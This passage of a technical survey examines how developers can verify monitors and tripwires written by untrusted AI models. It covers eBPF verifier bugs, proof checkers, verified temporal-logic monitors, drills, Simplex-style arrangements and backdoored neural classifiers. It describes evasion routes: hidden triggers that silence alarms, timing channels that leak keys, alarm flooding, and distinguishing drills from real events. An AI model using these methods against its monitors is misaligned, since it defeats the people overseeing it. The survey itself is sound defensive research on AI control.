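Producing the proof, long an obstacle, is also getting easier. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues) uses language models to automate the search for proofs about systems software. A developer can reasonably ask a model that writes a monitor to write the invariants and the proof too.

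### The Linux verifier and its faults

Linux takes a different approach from proof-carrying code. Its extension system, eBPF, which descends from the Berkeley Packet Filter, runs small programs inside the kernel for networking, security and performance monitoring. A tripwire could be an eBPF program. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) argue in *shirudo* that AI agents are now the natural choice for writing eBPF programs that patch running systems or show what those systems are doing.

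An eBPF program arrives without a proof, so a part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier examines the possible paths through the program before it runs. The verifier tries to establish that the program will finish, that its memory accesses are safe, and that it uses only permitted kernel functions. To do this, it tracks the range of values each register might hold and which of the register's bits are known.

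This analysis is complicated, and an error in it can let a hostile program take over the machine. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) report in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel* that their tool Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 versions of the kernel. Later changes happened to fix all of them. Linux developers now run Agni as part of their routine tests. LWN, a Linux news site, reported at least 73 bug fixes between versions 6.3 and 6.13, counting only changes confined to the verifier's main file. Some of those bugs may not have affected safety.

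Sun and Su (2025) propose a second defence in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*: a system that stops a program if a value leaves the range that the verifier predicted. It cut the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slowed programs by 1.2% on average, which seems little to give up for protection against an error in the analysis. Neither defence covers everything, because eBPF programs can also call kernel functions. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that some of these functions bypass the verifier's guarantees.

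The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte storage area. The program writes u bytes at the start and then at most 800 − u bytes after them, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks u and 800 − u separately. It calculates that each is at most 800, adds the two limits to get 1,600, and rejects the program.

### Bringing proofs into Linux

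A producer who can prove such a program safe now has a way to say so, at least on experimental versions of Linux. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to the kernel, introduced a system called BCF. When the verifier can't establish that an access is safe, the kernel pauses and writes down a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe. For the storage example, the formula is

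0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800

A solver outside the kernel proves that no value of u satisfies it, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while the solver, which the kernel does not have to trust, can have more than 500,000. With BCF, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took under about three seconds to check. In a later version by Cai and Nagarakatte, the compiler writes the proofs in advance and stores them with the program, as Necula and Lee's producers did.

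The safety guarantee then depends on the checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted the producer's conclusion without testing it. Some of its rules were wrong for the fixed-size numbers that computers use, and other bugs caused invalid memory accesses. The researchers showed that a kernel with this checker would accept forged proofs, which could let it load unsafe programs. About 7.2% of the steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation were of kinds the checker didn't test, so ordinary use had regularly run the faulty code without revealing the problem.

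Their replacement, Keel, comes with a formal proof in the proof assistant Lean that it accepts a refutation only if the formula has no solution. They also proved that it handles memory safely and that its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the input's size. Claude Code and Gemini helped write these proofs, but Lean checks them, so their correctness doesn't depend on the models. Keel reached the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 real program files in the test, rejected the forged proofs, and checked proofs 1.3 times faster overall.

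Keel still relies on the eBPF verifier to generate the formula, and on a C compiler and several other components. If the formula misdescribes the program, even a perfect checker will approve a proof of the wrong claim. Both BCF and Keel keep the verifier's analysis and use proofs only where that analysis fails, so the verifier's existing faults remain. Linux doesn't appear to have adopted BCF, since Cai and colleagues had to apply its patches to a test kernel.

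*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a more thorough change. The producer would supply loop invariants and other facts about the whole program, and a small checker would confirm them without searching. Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has a prototype for some eBPF programs, and early results suggest it does particularly well on larger ones. Fink considers the safety policy a central difficulty. It has to cover every instruction and kernel function a program can use, and somebody has to update it as Linux changes.

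### Certificates for an agent's actions

Proof-carrying code requires access to the code and is little help if the program is a large neural network or belongs to another company. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching proofs to an AI agent's actions instead. Before the agent pays an invoice or books a flight, it would have to supply a short certificate showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy.

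Gabbay first turns the policy into arithmetic, with 0 for "satisfied" and any positive number for "violated". The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may send a file only to address 3 or address 5, and only if an approval flag s is 1. For an address t, the policy becomes

(t − 3)² × (t − 5)² + (s − 1)² = 0

Sending to address 5 with approval gives 0, so the policy allows it. Sending to address 4 with approval gives 1, and so does sending to address 5 without approval.

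A cryptographic proof system then produces a short proof that the equation holds. The receiving system checks this proof without repeating the agent's computation, and blocks the action if the check fails. The agent can keep some of the data private. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action and the settings of the proof system, so an agent can't simply reuse a proof it made for a different action.

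The receiver could do the arithmetic directly for a policy as simple as this one. The cryptography is worthwhile only when the computation is long or the data is secret, and Gabbay's paper doesn't measure how much computation it would take to produce the proofs. A certificate also depends on cryptographic assumptions and covers one action, whereas a safety proof for code covers every later run. Gabbay points out that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler that turned it into equations was free of bugs.

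*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested certificates without this cryptography in a controlled file system. An agent had to state each action in a fixed format, and Lean checked it against preconditions before the action could take effect. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the test injected and no legitimate ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. Lean checked exactly what the policy required, but the policy lacked some necessary clauses, so the system missed its target of 95%.

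### A safety policy for the flow example

A safety policy for the monitor in the flow example could have four rules:

1. Read only the record of data flows and a private working area.
2. Write only to the working area and the alarm channel, which accepts one answer per run, either "alarm" or "no alarm".
3. Finish within a fixed number of steps for each flow in the record.
4. Keep nothing from one run to the next.

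The rules about reading and writing closely resemble the packet-filter policy, and developers who don't want to deal with proofs can enforce them with an ordinary sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks any access the rules don't allow. Resetting the monitor before every run enforces the rule against keeping anything between runs, though the monitor could still change its behaviour after a certain date if the record contains dates.

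The time limit is harder to prove because a search for a path has to use loops. Keel's method would work here. The program starts with a budget proportional to the size of its input and subtracts from it before any work whose running time depends on the input. When the budget runs out, Keel rejects the proof it was checking, and a monitor should raise an alarm. The proof of the time limit then only has to show that the program always subtracts from the budget before doing such work, which is much easier than predicting how long each search will take. In Keel, tracking the budget added only about 2% to the checking time for the ten largest proofs.

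A limit on steps still leaves a timing channel, a way to send information through how long a program takes. Necula and Lee deliberately excluded the processor's cache and timing from their model, so a proof in their system can't rule out this channel. Suppose the monitor may run for up to a second, and an accomplice can measure its running time to the nearest millisecond. The monitor can then run for any of about 1,000 distinguishable durations, so it can send about 10 bits per run. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key from the record in 26 runs while obeying all four rules.

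Developers can close most of this channel by releasing every answer exactly when the full second is up. Other programs on the same machine might still detect the monitor's activity through the shared cache, so a monitor that reads very sensitive records should probably run on its own machine. The monitor can also leak information through the alarm channel, one bit at a time, by raising false alarms in a pattern. If the monitor supplies certificates for its answers, the developers need to allow another output for them that only the checker can read.

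### The monitor that never alarms

This monitor satisfies all four rules:

```
def monitor(flows):
    return "no alarm"
```

A monitor that reports "no leak" for every record without reading it would be the easiest of all monitors to prove safe, even though it would miss every leak. It writes only a permitted answer, finishes immediately and stores nothing. Its running time doesn't depend on the record, so it can't reveal anything about the record through timing.

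Necula and Lee's packet filters had the same limitation. Their postcondition was "true", so a filter that rejected every message would have passed the check. The eBPF verifier doesn't check whether a program does its job either. Kogias (2025) stresses this in slides that mention firewalls and AI-written code as reasons to care. A monitor that searches properly for paths but answers "no alarm" whenever it meets a hidden trigger has a less obvious fault, but it would pass too, because it reads and writes nothing that it shouldn't.

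Developers should still insist on a safety policy, but it only restricts what the monitor can do. To rule out a monitor that wrongly stays silent, they would need a proof that the code meets a postcondition about its answer, such as "if the record contains a path from P to N, the answer is 'alarm'".

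## What can be confirmed about a monitor or a tripwire?

For many monitors, a proof of this kind already exists. It comes from runtime verification, a field in which programs compare the events of a running system with a formal description of what should happen. Much of the field's work concerns ordinary bugs. For example, *PyMOP A Runtime Verification Tool for Python* describes a tool that monitored the tests of 839 projects and found 156 bugs, of which developers confirmed or fixed 84.

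In runtime verification, developers usually write the pattern as a formula, and a general monitor takes the formula and the log as inputs. This helps when the author is an untrusted model, because the model only has to supply a line of logic, and nobody has to run a program it wrote.

### One formula and a short log

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "since" to ordinary logic. Suppose developers require that whenever an agent opens a protected file x, some person y signs this off one or two minutes later. They could write:

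open(x) → ◇[1,2] ∃y. sign(x, y)

The arrow means "implies" here, ◇[1,2] means "at some point one to two minutes from now", and ∃y means "there is a y such that". Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, work through a formula of this form on a log like this one:

| Minute | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 | open(d), open(e) |
| 2 | sign(d, Fay) |
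| 5 | sign(e, Fay) |

After minute 1, the monitor can't yet return a verdict for either file. The entry for minute 2 determines the verdict for d. File e could still get its sign-off at minute 3, so the monitor still has no verdict for e. The next entry is from minute 5, after e's deadline, so the monitor reports a violation for e.

The monitor gets the time only from the log. If the log had stopped after minute 2, its check would still be pending and nobody would be told about e. Developers who use formulas like this should have a trusted clock add an entry to the log every minute.

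Temporal logic can also express the order of events, which the specification of the flow example ignored. Writing ◆ for "now or at some earlier time", this formula is true only if data could really have travelled from P to N along the four-step route:

flow(C, N) ∧ ◆(flow(B, C) ∧ ◆(flow(A, B) ∧ ◆ flow(P, A)))

If the flow from C to N came before the flow from B to C, the formula is false and the monitor raises no alert. With variables in place of A, B and C, the formula covers every four-step route, but longer routes need longer formulas.

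### Which patterns can a finite log decide?

Many requirements concern everything that will ever happen, but a log is always finite. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore gives monitors three possible verdicts: true, false and undecided. A monitor returns true or false only if every possible continuation of the log would give the same result, so neither of these verdicts ever has to be changed.

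| Pattern | Example | Can a log confirm it? | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No agent ever opens the decoy | no | yes |
| Eventually | The backup finishes at some point | yes | no |
| Until | The agent stays offline until a person approves it | yes | yes |
| Infinitely often | The agent never stops reporting in | no | no |

A tripwire watches for violations of an "always" pattern. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that a monitor for such a pattern can only report a violation or remain undecided. The absence of an alarm therefore means only that the tripwire has detected no violation so far, however long it has been running.

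No finite log can settle the last pattern in the table, because an agent that has been silent for a year might still report in tomorrow. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, because a log can refute "The agent reports in at least every ten minutes." Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat monitorability as a matter of degree, with developers able to monitor more patterns if they demand fewer guarantees of a monitor.

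The log also has to contain the relevant evidence. Bollig describes a system in which faulty and correct runs look identical to an observer, so no monitor can detect the error, no matter who wrote the monitor. In another of his examples, every error shows up eventually but the delay has no upper limit, so a correct monitor may raise the alarm far too late. Developers should check for both problems before working on the monitor's code.

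### VeriMon, a monitor with a proof

Schneider and colleagues wrote a general monitor called VeriMon in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved it correct for a large class of formulas. The proof shows that everything VeriMon reports is true under the formula's formal meaning. It also shows that if the log so far is enough to establish that a violation occurred, VeriMon will report it after reading enough further entries. This second guarantee rules out missed alarms, including any caused by a hidden trigger, for every log and every formula in the class.

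The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines, which the researchers considered modest. Isabelle then generated about 2,800 lines of executable code. A February version of *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) documents the proof, which anyone with Isabelle can recheck.

VeriMon's main drawback was its speed. On one fairly complex formula, it processed about 4,000 events a second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly, the unverified tool it was modelled on. VeriMon's rate still amounts to about 350 million events a day, so many developers could accept the slower program.

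The researchers also used VeriMon to test two other monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, both written by experts who were trying to get them right. They generated thousands of random formulas, ran each on four random logs, and compared the results. MonPoly had two bugs. One made it report a violation at a position beyond the end of the log. The other, in a heavily optimised part of the code, gave wrong results for certain formulas that combine "and not" with "since". DejaVu missed violations of some formulas containing equalities, partly because its documentation gives those formulas a different meaning.

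In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues then verified many of the optimisations too. Their version, VeriMon+, took about 15,000 lines of Isabelle. On a formula that combines three kinds of event, at 1,000 events per time unit, VeriMon+ took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38. On a formula that finds the most frequent value, at 100 events per time unit, VeriMon+ was about a hundred times slower than MonPoly (29.9 seconds against 0.3). The comparison exposed further bugs in MonPoly, including one in how it handled old events leaving the time window when a formula used a maximum or minimum.

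A verified monitor such as VeriMon is useful even if it is too slow to run live. Developers could run a fast monitor written by an untrusted model during the day, then run VeriMon on the same log overnight. Comparing their results on the real log would expose any alarm the fast monitor missed, though up to a day late.

The proof doesn't cover the code VeriMon takes from MonPoly for reading formulas and logs, or the roughly 130 lines that connect that code to the verified part. If MonPoly's code misreads the formula, VeriMon will monitor the wrong thing even though the verified part works correctly. Some researchers have extended verification towards the hardware. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes using a verified compiler to translate a ground robot's monitors into machine code.

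### WhyMon, a monitor that explains its verdicts

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, takes the certificate approach instead. It presents WhyMon, an unverified monitor that supplies a proof object with each verdict. A verified program checks that object against the formula and the log.

Their example is a rule that an author may publish a file only if the author's manager approved it within the previous seven days. Part of the log reads:

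| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Merlin becomes manager of Bob and Charlie; Mallory approves file 152 |
| 4 | Merlin approves file 163 and stops managing Charlie |
| 10 | Charlie publishes file 152; Bob publishes file 163 |

Bob's publication follows the rule, and its proof object points to Merlin's approval on day 4. Charlie's publication of file 152 breaks the rule. Its proof object points to the publication and to the log entries for days 4 and 10, the only two from the previous seven days. Neither entry contains an approval of file 152. Mallory's approval is too old to count, so the checker doesn't need to determine whether Mallory was Charlie's manager.

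"By anybody" covers infinitely many possible names, so a checker can't go through them one by one. Lima and colleagues solved this by grouping the names that don't appear in the relevant part of the log. Those names all behave alike, so one argument covers them all.

This alarm depends on an entry being absent from the log, so WhyMon would raise a false alarm if the logging software lost an approval. In the flow example, a lost entry can instead cause a missed alarm. Developers should work out which of these errors a gap in the log would cause for each formula they use.

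The researchers proved that a valid proof object for a violation exists exactly when the log violates the formula, and that the same is true for satisfaction. The result covers formulas in which every operator about the future has a deadline and no two variables are compared for equality. The researchers generated a 1,700-line checker from 6,400 lines of Isabelle definitions and proofs. An untrusted model could rewrite all 4,500 lines of WhyMon itself without making a checked verdict less reliable.

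WhyMon is much slower than MonPoly. On a log of around 5 million entries from a Nokia data-collection project, WhyMon took 17 minutes 51 seconds to check one rule about deleting data, while MonPoly took 1 minute 10 seconds. WhyMon also produced far more output because it explains the verdict for every possible value, not only for violations.

VeriMon seems the better choice for developers who only want correct answers, because one proof covers every verdict. WhyMon's advantage is that people can read its explanations. Someone who sees why an alarm did or didn't occur may notice that the formula doesn't mean what they intended.

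### Tripwires and drills

A tripwire is hard to check mainly because it rarely has to raise an alarm. A broken tripwire that never raises one is still correct whenever nobody opens the decoy. If real openings are very rare, a year without alarms is about as likely with a broken tripwire as with a working one, so it is almost no evidence about whether the tripwire would miss an opening.

Developers can create the missing events themselves by holding drills:

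1. They freeze the tripwire's code, which must accept the list of decoys as an input.
2. A trusted person chooses the decoys at random, so the code's author can't have prepared for those particular files.
3. At random times, the trusted person opens a decoy in the way an AI agent would.
4. Somebody confirms that the alarm reached the people who would have to respond.

The last step tests what a proof about the tripwire's code leaves out, such as whether the system recorded the event and whether the alarm message arrived.

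The earlier 3/n rule applies, where n is the number of drills, not the number of quiet log entries. If 300 randomly chosen drills all succeed, developers can be 95% confident that the tripwire misses fewer than 1% of such events. This is useful for ordinary faults, such as failing on file names with unusual characters.

Passing drills is very little evidence that a tripwire works if its code can tell a drill from a real event. Suppose every drill comes from the security team's account. A tripwire that raises an alarm only for that account would pass any number of drills and miss every real opening of a decoy. Choosing the decoys at random doesn't help, because the code is reacting to the account rather than the decoy.

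In Bollig's notes, an event is opaque to an observer if nothing the observer sees can prove that the event happened. Drills should be opaque to the tripwire, so that everything it reads during a drill could equally have come from a real opening. This is hard to achieve if the tripwire reads the full log, because the people running the drills would have to imitate the accounts, times and surrounding activity of a real opening, and they might overlook some differences.

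Giving the tripwire less to read is much easier. A small trusted program can reduce each log entry to the name of the opened file and pass on one name at a time. A drill and a real opening of the same decoy then give the tripwire exactly the same input. If the tripwire's code is also frozen, starts each call from the same state, and has no access to a clock or random numbers, it must give the same answer both times. One successful drill per decoy then shows that the tripwire will respond to every later opening of that decoy, as long as the rest of the system works.

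No drill can show that a misbehaving agent would open the decoy. An agent that recognises a decoy can leave it alone, and a working tripwire will then raise no alarm. The list of decoys therefore has to be kept from the agent, which is another reason to confine the tripwire that reads it.

### Letting a simple monitor overrule a complex one

Developers sometimes want to use a complex monitor that they can't verify. Control engineers have a standard arrangement for similar cases, called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple decision module checks for danger and, when necessary, switches control to a simple backup controller. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

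In one aircraft system mentioned in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup controller just performs a predefined roll and pull. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), a decision module and backup controller that engineers certify in advance keep the machine under proper control even if the complex controller has bugs. *S3A* applies this design to a controller infected with malware, which is closer to the case of a hostile author, and moves the trusted parts to a separate chip.

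The backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

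When the complex component is a monitor, the dangerous output is a wrong "no alarm". An untrusted tool should therefore be able to add alarms but not cancel the trusted monitor's alarms. The combined system raises an alarm if either monitor does, so it can miss only the events that both miss.

Suppose the trusted monitor catches 60 of 100 leaks and the untrusted one is supposed to catch 90. If the untrusted monitor can raise alarms but can't cancel the trusted monitor's, the pair catches at least 90 leaks when the untrusted monitor works as promised and at least 60 when it is hostile. If the untrusted monitor could cancel alarms, a hostile one could reduce the number of leaks caught to zero.

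People will be tempted to break the rule by letting a capable model filter alarms, because simple monitors tend to raise many false ones and the model could probably sort the real ones from the rest quite well. Filtering cancels some alarms, and ranking them can have the same effect. If staff have time to read only 50 of 200 alarms a day, they won't read the one that the model ranks last. One safe exception is a cancellation that comes with a certificate, because the trusted checker then makes the decision.

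Added alarms can also do harm, because a hostile tool could raise so many that staff stop reading any alarms, including those from the trusted monitor. Developers can limit this by putting the untrusted tool's alarms in a separate queue and reading the trusted monitor's alarms first.

Simplex works well for aircraft partly because engineers know a simple manoeuvre that is safe. Here the guarantee is only as good as the trusted monitor, so if that monitor catches few leaks, the whole system might also catch few.

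### When it is cheaper to write the tool yourself

With its input reduced to a single file name, a tripwire only needs to look up that name in a list:

```
def tripwire(name, decoys):
    return "alarm" if name in decoys else "no alarm"
```

It would be a waste of effort to have an untrusted model write this program and then run drills to check it for a hidden trigger. Drills are still worthwhile for testing the logging and alarm delivery.

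The flow example is nearly as simple. This program finds every place that data from P can reach:

```
def monitor(flows):
    reached = {"P"}
    while True:
        new = {y for (x, y) in flows if x in reached} - reached
        if not new:
            return "alarm" if "N" in reached else "no alarm"
        reached |= new
```

It is no longer than the checker for the monitor's certificates. It rereads the record for each step of the search, so it could be slow on long routes, but a standard search method would fix that with a few more lines of code.

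Developers should usually write the tool themselves, or use a verified one such as VeriMon, when a direct program is fast enough and about as short as the checker an untrusted tool would need. They should still test or verify their own code, but they don't have to guard against a deceptive author. Checking an untrusted tool makes more sense for problems like the flow example with 100 switches, or when the tool's main benefit is speed.

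### What developers can confirm

The table assumes that the untrusted model wrote the monitor and that developers can freeze its code.

| Property | Method | Strength of the evidence | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement: the monitor reads and writes only what it should | Sandbox, or a safety proof for the code | Covers every run, but not leaks through timing | The safety policy, and the sandbox or proof checker |
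| Termination: the monitor always answers in time | Deadline, with a missing answer counted as an alarm, or a proof with a step budget | Covers every run | The clock and the program that enforces the deadline, or the proof checker |
| Correct alarms: every alarm matches the formal pattern | A path or proof object with each alarm | Proof, one alarm at a time | The checker, the log and the code that reads it |
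| No missed alarms for a formal pattern | A correctness proof for the monitor, as for VeriMon, or a certificate for every "no alarm" | Proof, for every log or for each checked answer | The proof checker or certificate checker, the formula, the log and the code that reads them |
| No missed alarms for an informal danger | Drills, and a trusted monitor whose alarms nobody else can cancel | Statistical at best, and only for events like those in the drills | The people who choose the drills, and their idea of the danger |

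## What if the monitor is a neural network?

Nobody has a formula for "the agent misled its user", so developers usually use a neural network to detect that kind of behavior. Some train a classifier, a network that sorts records into "alarm" and "no alarm", on labelled examples. Others prompt a language model for a verdict. There is still code to inspect, but it does little more than multiply tables of numbers in a fixed order. The monitor's quality depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and there can be billions of them.

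The specification is also weaker. Developers can't define the right answer for every record, so they ask for a low error rate on typical records instead. A monitor that reads a million records a day and gets 99% right still makes 10,000 mistakes a day. An untrusted model that trains the network can keep it 99% accurate while choosing which records it gets wrong.

Checking the arithmetic doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a network with a backdoor gives the wrong answer even when every multiplication is right. Freivalds' test can only confirm that a computer multiplied the tables correctly, and self-correction can only repair occasional errors.

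### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside service to train a classifier. The service returns the classifier but secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change any input slightly to get the answer it wants.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and hands the verifier either an honestly trained network or one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell which one it is noticeably more often than half the time. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that such backdoors exist in two settings:

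| | Verifier can only run the network | Verifier sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier gets | Answers to any inputs it chooses | The architecture, weights, training data and random numbers used |
| Training methods covered | All | Two methods for networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or (for the second method) the planted-clique problem is |
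| If somebody sees a triggered input | It doesn't help them make another | They can trigger any input |

In the first setting, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered network and the original disagree. This remains true if the verifier later gets the weights, although the weights might reveal that somebody added something. In the second setting, the service runs exactly the training method the client asked for, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

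Real monitors are mostly deep networks, which the second result doesn't cover. This is only slightly reassuring, because the theorem shows what an attacker can provably hide from any efficient test, and a verifier weaker than the author can run far fewer of those tests. There are also related results for larger networks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists a 2024 construction by Draguns and co-authors for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The construction is meant to prevent even someone who has the weights from triggering the hidden behaviour.

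Extra training by the client may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that anybody can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. They left open whether the backdoors in the second setting can survive further training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of self-correction that cleans a network's answers whether or not the network has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

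Suppose the correct score depends linearly on the input, and the developers don't trust the network's score for one particular input. They draw a straight line through that input and pick two other points on it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like a random input. The network is right on most random inputs, so it is probably right on both. If the points lie 2 and 3 steps along the line from the original input and score 7 and 9, the score rises by 2 per step, so the original input should score 3. The developers repeat this with other lines and take the median of the results, without ever using the network's own score for the original input.

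For scores like this, the defence needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features. The paper has similar results for polynomials and for some rules about yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. In that last case, the method produces a whole clean classifier.

The defence requires the network to be accurate on average, which developers can check with a modest random sample. It also requires the true answers to follow a simple rule of the right kind, on inputs spread evenly over a known range. In general, developers have to assume this second condition.

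Real monitors fall far short of the second condition. Log entries and chat messages aren't evenly distributed, and whether an agent misled somebody isn't a linear function of the words it used. The network must also be very accurate, because extending a line magnifies errors. With 1,000 features, the basic version guarantees a score to within 0.1 only if the network's own scores are usually within 0.000005. If a monitoring task were that close to linear, developers could probably fit the linear function themselves.

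Some condition like this is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the right answers have no structure, no method that only queries the network can clean it with much less work than training a new one would take.

A simpler defence adds random noise to the input and averages the network's answers. It works if triggers change the input by less than some known amount, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make the network give wrong answers on an input and all the inputs near it.

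### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender might also wait until a suspicious input turns up and then ask whether it is a trigger. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, studied this in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
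2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes an altered function, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, repeats this many times, and has the learned functions vote on the input in question. A small sample rarely includes an altered answer, so the vote usually recovers the unaltered one. This defence therefore works best against rare triggers, which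 testing has almost no chance of finding.

When time is limited, whether a defence exists depends on the type of function. If a fast method can learn functions of that type from examples, a fast defence exists. Decision trees have an even faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. An input that reaches an answer only after 40 yes-or-no questions is suspicious, because only about one random input in a trillion would follow that route.

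If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong form of program scrambling) exist, no fast defence works for all programs of moderate size (polynomial-size circuits). Large neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no fast defence works for all such networks either. A fast defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

The bigger problem for a monitor is the second step of the game, where the trigger is chosen at random. An untrusted model would choose its own trigger, and Christiano and colleagues explain that defence becomes impossible if the attacker picks the trigger before writing the honest function. They describe the random trigger as the flaw in their analogy to an AI model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. They are more hopeful about defenders who can see how training went, since a full record might reveal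 a trigger hidden in the finished weights. Developers who let an untrusted model train a monitor should therefore keep the data, code and random numbers used in training.

### If the untrusted model only labels the data

Developers may run the training themselves and use the untrusted model only to label examples, which limits what the model can hide. Kaneko proved in October that a backdoor which enters only through the labels can't have cryptographic protection. If training on the bad labels produces a network that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the training won't install it.

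Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. After 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule mixed all 16 positions using secret multipliers. With that rule, the attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both sides did no better than guessing.

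But the defender needs examples of triggers, and a developer who suspects that a monitor is backdoored may have none. Kaneko used an existing search method to look for triggers made up of several particular strings that had to appear together. The method worked with up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The backdoored models in these tests also printed a fixed, hostile sentence when triggered, which made the backdoor noticeable, whereas a backdoored monitor would only output "no alarm", as it normally does nearly all the time.

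The theorem doesn't apply if the untrusted model also designs the training inputs around a secret. Developers should collect the inputs themselves, even if they can't label them all.

### Proofs about the network itself

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate particular networks are. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what algorithm a trained network uses. The team trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to.

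The researchers then wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved that this minimum is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a verifier program that receives the weights and an explanation of the network. The explanation works much like a certificate, so it could come from an untrusted model. A wrong explanation would weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

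| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the way the network divides into three parts | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. This is partly because an explanation is never exact. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. In one case this made the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

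A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible records of 1,000 tokens. At least one researcher who works on formal verification for AI security regards Compact Proofs as roughly a negative result, and proofs about trained networks in general as unworkable, because they would take too much computation for large models. The published numbers support that view. Much better AI provers might find explanations that people miss, but Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors in a network don't build up.

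Even if this kind of proof took little compute, it would not suit a monitor, because a single input that the proof doesn't cover is enough for a backdoor. A guarantee of 95.3% on this toy task leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for.

Later work hasn't changed the situation much. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained tight guarantees much faster than running every input would have, but only for about half of its small networks, the ones the researchers understood. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the error term from such proofs to measure how features interfere with one another, which is useful for interpretability but doesn't verify a monitor.

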